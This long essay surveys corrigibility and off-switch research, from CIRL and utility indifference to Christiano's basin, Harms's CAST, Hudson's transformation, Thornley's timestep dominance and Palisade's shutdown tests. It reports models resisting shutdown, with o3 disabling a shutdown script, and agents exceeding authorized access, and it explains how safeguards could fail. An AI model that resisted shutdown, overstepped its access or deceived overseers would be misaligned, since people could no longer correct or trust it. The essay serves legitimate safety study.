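Making a machine so unsure of itself that it always asks would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but beyond a point it also reduced the robot's usefulness, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose among. A robot that has no idea what its user wants can't pick a sensible plan to propose.

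### More than one round

The original game ends after a single decision, so a robot that lets itself be switched off misses no later rounds. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) examines longer games. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes one action in the first round, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that the action was bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other action may be good. Its best policy is to stay on, skip the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next one.

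The problem arises because the human can give only two answers. If she could also say "wait," she would do so when some other action was worth trying, so an instruction to switch off would mean that no other action was. A robot that trusts her judgment would then have no reason to stay on.

But longer games also make her judgment worse, because a plan with many steps is harder to assess than a single action. The robot could ask about one small action at a time, but then she would have to approve every mug it picks up and every plate it rinses. If she values her time, the robot will do better by her standards if it sometimes acts without asking.

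A commenter doubted that people can safely judge small actions, because someone asked to approve individual bits sent over an internet connection would not know their combined effect.

The failures in these examples are fairly mild. The robot that disobeys the instruction to switch off mostly pauses or looks for more information, and it is unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. For this reason, the essay suggests treating openness to correction as a matter of degree. The same commenter wasn't persuaded that this makes the design nearly safe, and thought the serious problems come from errors in the robot's model of the human rather than from human error. The commenter argued that an irrational human causes little trouble if the robot knows exactly how she is irrational.

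### When the machine's model of people is wrong

Shah had tried to get around this by learning people's mistakes from data. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he described splitting a person into a reward function for what she wants and a planner that turns it into behavior, including her mistakes. But many combinations of reward and planner fit the same behavior, since someone who plans perfectly for one reward acts exactly like someone who plans as badly as possible for the opposite reward.

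When Shah and his co-authors trained neural networks to learn both parts at once from simulated behavior, without further assumptions, the inferred rewards were useless, since a system that optimized them earned about zero on average. The researchers got better results when they assumed that the person acted close to optimally, or when they already knew her rewards on some of the tasks.

The usual shortcut is to assume that people's mistakes are random and that they are more likely to choose better actions. This goes wrong when somebody makes the same mistake every time. If Nora always puts off security updates and regrets it, a system that relies on this assumption will tend to infer that she likes old software.

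*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this kind of error affects the off switch. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, so a correctly programmed robot has good reason to listen to her. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

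The faulty robot is still uncertain about what the human values, but the risky action now looks better in both cases, so its uncertainty no longer matters. It takes that action whatever she tells it. It assumes that she usually knows best but occasionally makes mistakes, so it can treat her objection as a mistake. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is bad, and the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so she would do better not to play.

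Giving the human a shutdown command changes nothing, because the robot evaluates that command in the same way. Carey then supposed that the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. The payoff is 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, so the expected value of the game is 0.9.

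Even this holds only while the robot can't avoid the situations in which the command works. If the faulty robot can avoid them, it does. Carey tried rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. With a large reward, the healthy robot also shut itself down, which made it useless. When the reward exactly offset what the robot would lose by shutting down, small incentives decided the result. The button worked if the robot lost slightly more than it gained by avoiding it, but failed if the robot could get some small benefit from the button's parts.

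A sign error is a crude mistake, and Carey assumed the 10%. But he argued that a wrong starting probability would do the same damage, and his subtler example is more worrying. Some researchers had proposed that a robot should first follow a person's orders and act by itself only if it predicts her well. Suppose Nora always archives old files, and the robot's model doesn't distinguish archiving from deleting. The robot correctly predicts "remove the old files" every time, so it starts acting by itself and deletes them.

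Carey concluded that the off switch should not depend on the rest of the system being correct. He wanted a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify, attached to a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought this quite feasible but didn't show how to build it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes the difficulty for a wider class of agents, those that maximize expected reward while uncertain about the state of the world. Switching off gives the agent a reward of 0 forever, while some states that people regard as catastrophic still give a positive reward. An agent that can remain in such a state will generally collect more reward by staying on. Reasoning carefully about which state it is in doesn't help, because the mistake is in the reward assigned to those states.

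### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the machine starts out very uncertain. A machine that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to defer only until it has learned what it needs to know. In the example of the files, deferring to Nora is worth only 10(1 − p) more than acting at once, even if she never errs. That is 4 when p is 0.6, 0.5 when it is 0.95, and 0.01 when it is 0.999. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference, where "fully updated" means that the machine has taken in all the evidence it can get.

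If the machine has learned the right thing, no harm is done, because it will do what Nora wants without being told. But its way of learning may be slightly wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a machine has somehow learned to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded by Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game.) The machine doesn't know the color, so people try to persuade it that they would choose better and that it should let them switch it off. Instead, it asks them for their favorite color, and when they say red, it starts making red paperclips.

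The argument for deference compares what the machine would do on its best guess with what people would do if it stood aside. If the machine considers many goals possible and people know which is right, standing aside is clearly better. Yudkowsky points out that the machine could instead refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it knows the right goal, and then act on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen a gap of this kind in their model. In their game, the robot can learn about the goal only from the human's decision. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the files example, this could have a higher expected value than asking. At p = 0.6, asking the Nora who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. Blocking the switch and settling the question with certainty from her old emails would be worth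 6, if the assistant could do it.

A machine that foresees all this may resist being switched off even before it has learned anything, because it can't keep learning once it is off. Making the machine believe that human behavior reveals little about the goal doesn't solve the problem, because it then has less reason to trust people's decisions to switch it off. A machine that learns goals by a certain rule will also by default resist changes to that rule, just as a machine with a fixed goal would resist changes to the goal.

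Another difficulty is that a machine might influence what it learns. One forum commenter imagined a robot that can either run an errand itself or have the goods delivered, which uses less energy. If its rule is that the human wants whatever she says she wants when asked, the robot can save energy by getting her to say "delivery." The learning process has to be designed so that the machine can't expect to steer its conclusions toward those it prefers.

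Russell disagreed with parts of this case. He accepted that telling a machine to find out what people value doesn't guarantee success, but thought it much more tractable than writing the values down. He compared the problem to finding the square root of a number with a trillion digits. Nobody can guess the root, but a programmer can write a procedure that finds it and prove it correct. He also maintained that if the machine starts with weak assumptions about people's goal and converges gradually, it would let them switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

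Yudkowsky granted that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he argued that this does not help with the off switch. People would need to stop a machine that used such a rule only if the rule were faulty, and in that case they would be unable to stop it.

The second half of that claim is too strong for the machines in these examples. How soon a machine stops deferring to people depends on what else it can learn and on its estimates of how reliable people are and how much it could lose. It might remain uncertain, and therefore open to correction, throughout its working life. But Yudkowsky and Carey are right that uncertainty protects people only against errors the machine treats as possible. Protection against other errors requires a safeguard that doesn't depend on the machine's calculations.

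### Common sense and norms

The first design on Shah's January list, the instruction follower with common sense, is meant to provide that protection through the way it carries out orders. If Nora asks for an analysis by Friday and cancels it on Thursday, the system stops. It also doesn't make itself hard to reach on Wednesday to improve its chance of finishing, and Nora doesn't need to tell it not to.

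Shah suggested that such a system could infer and follow human norms. He divided the problem of learning values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He thought that ordinary AI research would solve the first part, and that catastrophes come from systems that don't know what not to do. People learn what not to do fairly well. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, and a contract with a cleaner doesn't have to forbid deliberately breaking vases.

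He thought norms were probably much easier to infer than values, and some of the evidence for them is visible in people's surroundings. A clean carpet suggests that people shouldn't cross it in muddy shoes, and an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people take care not to knock it over. Norms also differ from a person's aims, narrow or otherwise. They belong to a group, many of them only forbid things, and they usually allow a wide range of behavior without singling out the best.

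Shah rejected the goal-directed version of this design, which maximizes obedience while avoiding anything people would call crazy, because it brings back the worry that a slightly wrong goal means big trouble. Suppose such a machine receives Nora's order for the analysis. It searches for the plan most likely to finish by Friday and discards any that people would call crazy. It would rule out disconnecting her keyboard, but it might run the job on a remote computer that happens to have no cancel button, since people run jobs remotely for many reasons. It would then avoid her next order without doing anything that looks odd.

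Shah wanted a version in which staying within reach is part of how the system works on any task, rather than a test applied to finished plans. But he acknowledged that norm following isn't obviously expressible as an optimization problem, which makes it hard to fit into existing training methods.

One reader of Shah's essay on norms asked whether an intelligent goal-directed system would just find the nearest strategy that its norms don't block. Shah thought this very likely if the norms were hard-coded and never changed. If they developed as fast as the world did, he thought it might be fine, but it was too early to say. Another reader imagined a society that lets people say whatever they like and encourages them to be interesting. This is harmless among humans, but a machine with far greater skill might follow the same norm and produce something so interesting that nobody could stop reading.

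Obeying rules literally also causes problems. For example, a robot that never enters a home uninvited would stay outside even if the home were on fire. Shah answered that written rules are only a starting point, and that a system must infer from people's speech and behavior how they apply those rules.

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has developed this side of the idea. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) criticizes the plan to extract people's preferences and build them into AI systems. Human societies get self-interested people to cooperate by classifying behavior as acceptable or not, and these classifications change. Hadfield therefore considers fixed documents such as constitutions insufficient and wants AI systems that can keep up with the changes. The abstract of her talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, is also titled *Alignment is social* and proposes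 training models to give justifications that hold up in social debate and developing true jury procedures. This would fit Shah's condition that norms must keep developing, but it is a research program and does not yet show that such systems would stay within the norms they had learned.

### Assistants that go too far

Today's AI assistants resemble Shah's instruction follower more closely than any system available when he described it. People give them instructions in ordinary language, and they usually fill in what a sensible person would take for granted. Most of the time they also accept a change of plan partway through a task.

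Reports from 2026 describe AI agents exceeding their authorized scope, both in developers' own tests and on outside systems. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had also abandoned their assigned task, though many of them were acting together.

These cases are evidence against the hope that a good command of language automatically brings common sense. The norm against using access that nobody gave you is among the most basic in working life, and a capable language model can explain it well.

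They are still an imperfect test of Shah's idea, because nobody built these systems to his description. Developers train such agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, so an agent that oversteps to complete one may be an example of the goal-directed version he warned against, in which common sense filters plans chosen for other reasons. An agent might also overstep without resisting correction, for example by using a password it shouldn't have but stopping when told to. News reports are mostly about failures, so they don't show how often agents stay within bounds.

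An agent's behavior alone doesn't show whether it misjudged its limits or recognized them and carried on. A new employee who opens the wrong filing cabinet may have misunderstood her instructions or ignored them. Developers could partly answer this question by describing the same action to the model in a separate conversation and asking whether it was authorized. If the model classifies the action as unauthorized but the agent takes it anyway, teaching it more norms is unlikely to help.

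## Corrigible assistants: staying open to correction

When an assistant goes too far, its user has to be able to stop it and change how it works. A corrigible assistant lets her do this and helps her. Two works titled *Corrigibility* give the word different meanings. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) started with an agent that maximizes a utility function and tried to remove its reasons for resisting correction. Christiano (2017) described an agent that stays open to correction because its user wants it to.

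Shah's January list relies on Christiano's meaning of "corrigible", because Shah wanted a system without a utility function, which designers could get wrong. The older meaning starts with a system that has a utility function, the kind Shah wanted to replace.

### An agent that doesn't care about its off switch

Soares and colleagues said a corrigible agent should let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It also shouldn't deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell someone. Any new agents it builds should be corrigible too.

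A simplified version of the problem has a single button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written one utility function for ordinary work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. The agent uses the second only if someone presses the button.

The agent's behavior then depends on the value it assigns to shutting down. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent could spend effort blocking the button, which lowers that chance to 10%, or provoking the programmers, which raises it to 90%. Either effort reduces the value of its work to 9.

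| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth only 2, less than working, the agent blocks its shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 20, more than working, the agent tries to get itself shut down and might frighten the programmers into pressing the button. It leaves the button alone when the two are worth the same.

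No fixed number stays right for long, because the agent's circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery, for example, it can do more with its time than before, so it gains a reason to protect itself. The agent therefore needs something that adjusts to keep the two cases equal.

That idea came from Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A sufficiently clever AI would take control of the explosives or the guard, so he proposed making the AI indifferent instead.

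The version that Soares and colleagues tested adds a correction to the agent's utility whenever someone presses the button. If *a* is the agent's first action, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where U_N is the utility function for ordinary work and U_S is the one for shutting down. After a press, the agent receives U_S + f(a). The first term pays the agent for the work it will miss, and the second takes away whatever it expected to gain from shutting down. On average, it gets E[U_N | no press, a] in both cases, so it won't pay anything to influence the button. It still shuts down when someone presses, because by then nothing it does can change f(a), and the best it can do is maximize U_S.

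But this agent won't give up any utility to keep its off switch working either. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose the extra time needed to make the machines stop when someone presses the button lowers its utility by 0.01, while machines that keep running after a shutdown lower U_S by 1,000. The correction makes up for the whole 1,000, so the agent leaves out the stop function to avoid losing 0.01, and nobody can stop the machines. This agent fails the requirement in Arbital's *Utility indifference* that an AI want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

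The other failure is that the agent can gain by arranging for a press whenever things go badly, because it values each action by what happens if nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could also build an arm that presses the button after tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

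Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the problem with the coin. The problem with the machinery seemed harder to solve, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids that problem, but Soares and colleagues found that it still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles. Shutting down is also hard to define. For an agent halfway through constructing a building, it might mean letting go of its cranes at once, which could hurt someone, or spending days taking the building apart.

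They rejected the obvious fix, a penalty for deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for a way the penalty didn't cover. They compared the fix to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. None of their own proposals met all their requirements. They suggested that a solution might mean giving up utility maximization, but they didn't know what could replace it.

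### Obeying because the user prefers it

Christiano thought act-based agents could do without such corrections. His first claim is that a benign act-based agent will be corrigible if people want it to be. The argument has four steps:

1. A benign agent acts in accordance with its user's preferences.
2. An act-based agent considers her short-term preferences, meaning what she wants from it now.
3. Among other things, she wants it to stop when she tells it to, keep her informed and leave her in control.
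4. The agent therefore does these things. If she is unhappy with how corrigible it is, it has misjudged what she wants.

When Nora presses the off switch, such an agent turns off because she wants it to. It doesn't have to treat her command as evidence about some further goal, as the robot does in the off-switch game. It lets her change its preferences for the same reason. Omohundro had argued that almost all systems protect their utility functions, and he treated a system with preferences about its own utility function as an odd exception. Christiano expected such systems to become normal, since people care whether their machines resist change.

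The first step assumes that the agent understands Nora's preferences, but Christiano thought even a crude understanding would be enough for it to know that it should obey the off switch and not lie to her. He also thought it is much easier to notice that a plan misleads someone than to invent the plan. An agent clever enough to deceive Nora should therefore be able to predict that she would object, and it should get better at such predictions as it becomes more capable.

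Christiano was much less confident about an agent that shares its user's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. If the agent has the values slightly wrong, it will conclude that the user's corrections do harm, and the two become adversaries. Christiano thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning had the same weakness.

### The broad basin

Christiano's second claim is that a sufficiently corrigible agent will become more corrigible over time. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so they pass on any mistakes in those preferences. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its user's preferences. Even if it understands the user imperfectly, it knows the user would like its successor to understand them better. It therefore helps the user find its faults, and the improved version helps them find more.

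Christiano compared corrigibility to a broad basin. An agent that starts anywhere on the slopes rolls toward the bottom, becoming more corrigible, so designers don't have to make it perfectly corrigible at the start. He admitted that this was a simplification and that some small changes to an agent would still make it less corrigible. He gave roughly even odds that corrigibility is a clean concept that people can define in advance and use to analyze AI systems.

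In 2022 he offered an example that shows a limit of the basin. A cleaner breaks a valuable vase in your house. The cleaner could tell you, sweep up the pieces and say nothing, make a feeble attempt to hide what happened, or buy an identical vase and lie convincingly. You would rate the first response above the second and the second above the third. You would rate the fourth highest because you wouldn't know about the deception, even though you would hate it if you did.

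Honest responses and successful deceptions therefore both earn good ratings, but clumsy deceptions, which rate poorly, lie between them. A system that starts out honest and changes in small steps tends to stay in the basin, because small dishonesties lower its ratings. But convincing deception earns the highest ratings, so training that takes a large enough jump, or starts in the wrong place, will lead away from honesty.

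Carey's objection on Arbital, that a wide search will find the agent's mistakes about its user, also applies to corrigibility. Suppose Nora's assistant knows that she dislikes lies but has a slightly wrong idea of what counts as one. A search through a million possible messages may well find one that misleads her but isn't a lie by the assistant's definition.

Yudkowsky also thought people shouldn't rely on corrigibility that a machine learns from examples unless it was simple enough for them to write down and check. He worried that a system might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then draw extreme conclusions from the same principle once it became more intelligent. Christiano doubted that the system would consult corrigibility as a principle. He expected people to supervise the separate steps of its reasoning, so that openness to correction would shape how it thought.

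He did accept that learned corrigibility can fail when learning fails, for instance in unfamiliar circumstances, and so can't protect people against such failures. This is a serious concession, because people would especially want to correct a system that behaves unexpectedly in new circumstances.

### Staying corrigible while learning

Byrnes questioned whether an agent that keeps learning would stay in the corrigibility basin. Developers who train a system to reduce its prediction errors can be fairly sure that the errors will fall, because the training measures them. Nobody has a similar measure of corrigibility, which depends partly on why a system does something, so the system would have to keep itself corrigible. To do that, it must understand corrigibility, want to be corrigible, and know itself well enough to notice when it is becoming less so. New knowledge could damage its understanding,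 its motivation or its self-knowledge.

He illustrated this with a story about an AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants and also tends to adopt her attitudes toward people and things. It learns how much she loves her best friend. Then it reads a book arguing that when she empathizes with her friend, a little copy of him exists in her brain. The AI gradually starts to care about the friend for his own sake. It wonders what would happen if the supervisor tried to hurt him, and resolves to obey her in everything except that. It is then no longer corrigible, and it doesn't want to undo the change.

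Byrnes admitted that this was a made-up, humanlike story, but he thought the argument for the basin was one too. Shah replied that any goal can drift in this way. A system trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working for free. He saw no reason to be more pessimistic about corrigibility than about other goals. Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but he had thought the basin was supposed to solve it.

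They also disagreed about how much the number of possible changes matters. A learning system can change in millions of ways, and Byrnes thought the system was unlikely to catch every change for the worse. Shah objected that a single argument can cover countless cases. For example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 also shows that the answer isn't 3, 4 or any other number. Similarly, one reason for preserving corrigibility might apply to every kind of drift.

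Another commenter pointed out that the basin argument combines the claim that a corrigible system will stay corrigible with the claim that a partly corrigible system will help people make it fully corrigible. The commenter found the second claim less plausible, because many rough definitions of "do what we want" might not lead to their own correction. Shah thought a partly corrigible system could correct its definition because it would choose its changes intelligently, but he said it was much less obvious how good the initial definition had to be.

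Byrnes's story is a problem for both claims, because the change doesn't look like a fault to the AI. The supervisor may still notice and correct it, but only if the AI tells her about its new exception or she can find it by looking inside the AI. Byrnes suggested tools that check for corrigibility every time the system changes. Those tools would require people to recognize corrigibility in a network, which nobody can yet do.

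### Coffee or a cure for cancer

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked when he wrote the 2015 paper. He likes the idea of the basin but rejects the first of Christiano's claims. He doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge in a system that learns to satisfy people's short-term preferences, because few of those preferences are about corrigibility. For example, someone who sends a robot for coffee mostly wants coffee. A robot that could cure cancer instead might do that, because the person would prefer a cure. The result may be good, but the robot hasn't done as it was told, and next time it may be wrong about what people prefer.

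Early systems will also learn imperfect substitutes for preferences, such as praise and body language. Suppose a system loses 5 points for annoying its user by refusing to shut down, but earns 8 for pleasing her by finishing the job. It will refuse even if it predicts her annoyance correctly, because refusing still gains it 3 points overall.

Harms also disputed Christiano's argument that an agent can easily tell when it is considering a manipulative action. The agent would consider the action because it seemed likely to work well, and might not recognize it as manipulation. For instance, people often prefer flattery to criticism, so an agent that studies their preferences has some reason to flatter them.

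These objections are strongest against a system that adds up many separate satisfactions. An approval-directed agent predicts how Nora would rate an action as a whole, and she might give any disobedience a low rating, whatever else it achieved. But if she would forgive the robot for skipping the coffee to cure cancer, an approval-directed agent will skip the coffee too.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

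In 2024 Harms proposed CAST, or "corrigibility as singular target," a plan to make corrigibility an AI system's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) adapted it to large models trained on broad data. The system's one aim is to give a chosen person or group, the principal, the power to understand, correct and control it.

Potham and Harms illustrate this with short stories. In one, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. In another, the principal asks the agent to draw cats. The order corrects the agent's failure to draw cats, even though cat pictures might seem unrelated to anyone's power to correct it. The agent starts drawing and warns the principal that this will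 use up art supplies.

An agent with this goal is goal-directed in Shah's sense, because people could predict much of its behavior by working out what would keep the principal in control. Harms therefore needs a goal that doesn't bring the usual drives with it. He showed that such goals exist with Sleepy-Bot, a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off and which has no reason to take over the world first, however intelligent it is. Sleepy-Bot is useless, but a corrigible agent could do useful work and would still have no reason to protect its goal from the principal. It would keep itself running only as long as the principal wanted it to.

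Harms thinks this works only if the agent has no other top-level goal. If developers try to make it both corrigible and ethical, and its idea of ethics is slightly wrong, it may resist correction on ethical grounds. If it cares only about being corrigible, he hopes it will let people fix a slight mistake in its idea of corrigibility.

A corrigible agent will do bad things for a bad principal. If the principal orders a biological weapon, Harms's agent checks repeatedly that the principal understands the consequences and then builds it. He imagines the principal as a small group of wise and stable people who must agree before the agent acts. Obedience also makes it harder for AI systems to make agreements with each other. A reader asked Christiano how such a system could make a binding promise if its owner could always override it. He answered that an AI enforcing a treaty couldn't be corrigible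 to either side, and imagined a court overseeing it instead.

Harms took seriously the argument that corrigibility is "anti-natural," meaning that becoming competent pushes a system away from it. For example, a capable robot learns to protect its circuits from damage, and it could come to protect them from its owner too. Yudkowsky compared instilling corrigibility to teaching a system arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may survive training but disappear when the system meets unfamiliar sums. Harms didn't know whether this pressure would be stronger than the pull of the basin, and in 2024 he knew of no experiment demonstrating it.

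He also proposed a mathematical measure of the principal's power, but about a year later he found that it rewarded ruining the universe. The measure compares an imaginary case in which a person's actions reflect values other than her real ones with another in which her actions and values match. The agent's score is how well things go in the first case minus how well they go in the second. The agent can raise its score by obeying her when her actions and values don't match and making everything terrible when they do. Real people's actions mostly match their values, so they would get the terrible outcome. Harms advised discarding the measure and noted that none of the researchers who had read it had seen the problem.

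Conversations with other researchers, including Jeremy Gillen, also made Harms more doubtful about the basin. A system that behaves almost corrigibly may not be close to a corrigible design, just as a car that almost floats isn't almost a boat. Fixing the last flaws might then require a new design, and a change that large could push the system out of the basin. Harms also worried that the visible signs of a problem would disappear before the problem was fixed. An engineer who stops an engine from grinding can test on the road whether it works, but nobody can safely run such a test on a superintelligence.

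Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion with Harms, Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligence behave better on an early attempt. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms called his own plan extremely dangerous and said that slowing down AI development would be wiser.

The plan's biggest gap is evidence, because the paper reports no results. Potham and Harms propose to train models of increasing size, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and check whether corrigibility persists. In one test, the principal would tell a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with users, and later give it an order that conflicts with this. A corrigible model should follow the new order.

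### Turning any goal into a corrigible one

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, returns to the problem that Soares and colleagues left open. The method, published in October 2025, takes a goal and constructs a version of it that accepts correction. It starts with Q(a), the total future reward that the agent expects from action *a* under the original goal. Designers then do the following:

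1. Reward each action immediately with its Q(a), and have the agent maximize only the reward for the current step.
2. Let the agent reject updates, meaning changes to its goal or orders to shut down, at no cost.
3. Calculate Q(a) as if the agent were going to reject all updates, and give it that reward whether it rejects them or not.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts them.

The reward for action *a* is therefore

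Q(a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(a, reject) if it doesn't.

Suppose an assistant can do a task worth 10, but Nora will certainly stop it if she can. Unplugging her off switch reduces the value by 1. The values below assume a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 10.1 |
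| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The assistant ignores Nora under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it starts the task and stops when she tells it to. Because it can refuse without penalty, it has nothing to gain by unplugging the switch, and the bonus then gives it a reason not to refuse.

This resembles utility indifference, because in both methods the agent gets credit for work it may never do. But Hudson's agent should avoid the earlier agent's mistake with the coin. The earlier agent considered only the cases in which nobody presses the button, while Hudson's calculates what would happen if it ignored any press. In that case, if the little arm pressed the button after tails, the agent would carry on and still get 0, so the toss is worth 5 with or without the arm.

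Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until an update arrives, the agent achieves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The proof assumes that resisting updates has no value in itself under the original goal. The claim about performance also requires that an action's effects not depend on the agent's goal, except for the chance that the agent keeps that goal. Blocking the off switch must also have some downside for the agent, because otherwise it would have no reason not to block it.

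An extension of the theory covers agents that the first agent creates. Designers penalize the first agent for creating incorrigible ones, and its free option to reject updates also applies to all the agents it creates. This part of the theory is more artificial because it assumes that designers know which actions create an incorrigible agent. If the penalty is large, the agent also has a reason to look for an action that gets around the designers' definition of such actions.

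Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross a square that may send it a shutdown signal, but it can first press a button that disables the square. It should do so only when the square's signals aren't legitimate. Hudson compared the method with ordinary training, with small and large extra rewards for being updated, and with an agent that always has to accept updates. The transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while the others almost never did.

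In the other grid world, the agent earns rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks an unripe fruit under supervision, it gets an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behavior. A large reward for being updated also worked fairly well, but agents trained with it tended to walk past ripe fruit in search of a supervisor.

These are tiny environments, and Hudson hasn't tried the method on language models. The method removes only the agent's reasons to resist legitimate updates. The transformed agent otherwise pursues its original goal, including by gathering resources if they are useful. If Nora cuts the power instead of sending a proper command, the agent may have as much reason to stop her as before. An update can also come too late, as Hudson acknowledges, or people may not know what to change.

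### An agent with no preference about when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives up expected utility theory's assumption that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, and still have none if the musician's salary goes up by a dollar. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer becoming a musician.

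Thornley wants an agent with this kind of gap between futures of different lengths. Such an agent prefers finishing six reports by Monday to finishing five by Monday, but has no preference between either of these and finishing thirty by Friday. It works well for as long as it runs, but has no preference about how long that is.

Because an agent rarely knows when people will shut it down, Thornley adds a rule called timestep dominance. The agent compares two actions separately for each possible shutdown time, and rejects an action if another is at least as good at every time and better at some. For example, it would reject blocking the off switch if that meant finishing one fewer report at every possible shutdown time.

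| Shutdown time | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 reports | 4 reports |
| Friday | 30 reports | 29 reports |

Blocking the switch makes Friday more likely, and an ordinary maximizer would give up one report for that. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because blocking it would lose a report in each row. For the same reason, it won't give anything up to hide bad behavior from people who might shut it down. If neither of two actions is better in this sense, the agent takes the one with the higher expected utility.

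Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences, but it avoids being exploited through a series of swaps because it never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, an agent that prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B could swap A+ for B and then B for A, which would leave it worse off. Thornley's agent would keep B because it has already turned down A+, which it prefers to A.

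Harms objected that an agent with this rule acts just like one that maximizes utility over whole histories. Thornley agreed that one can always describe it that way, much as Shah's function U can describe a twitching robot. But he cares whether the agent will give something up to change when it shuts down, and the description doesn't determine that.

A more practical objection is that an agent can be dangerous without caring about shutdown. If it wants paperclips, it may manipulate people into helping it make more, and it may build factories that nobody can destroy because sturdy factories are efficient. Harms also imagined the agent creating a helper. Writing one like itself takes 99,000 keystrokes, while writing an ordinary paperclip maximizer takes 55,000, so it writes the maximizer, and shutting down the first agent then achieves little. Thornley answered that the agent at least wouldn't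 spend resources to hide what it had done, and that developers could also give it corrigible preferences among futures of the same length as a second safeguard.

Hudson argues that the agent could do its ordinary work badly, or even be incorrigible. Because it acts as if it can't affect how long it runs, its choices may depend heavily on what would happen if it ran for some very unlikely length of time.

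### Do language models accept shutdown?

Thornley's and Hudson's methods both address a problem that was hypothetical in 2015. By 2025 researchers could test working systems for it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had language models solve a series of simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The model could allow the shutdown or change the script that would carry it out.

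OpenAI's model o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 early runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still disabled the script in 7 of 100. Palisade later tested more models and found that some sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs under certain conditions, even when told not to interfere.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that the models had resisted in order to complete the task, not to protect themselves.

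Palisade's later results don't fully fit this explanation. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but didn't always end it. The models were also less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction to do so was in the system prompt, where developers set a model's general rules, even though models are supposed to give those rules more weight. Mentioning self-preservation in the instructions also affected the models' behavior.

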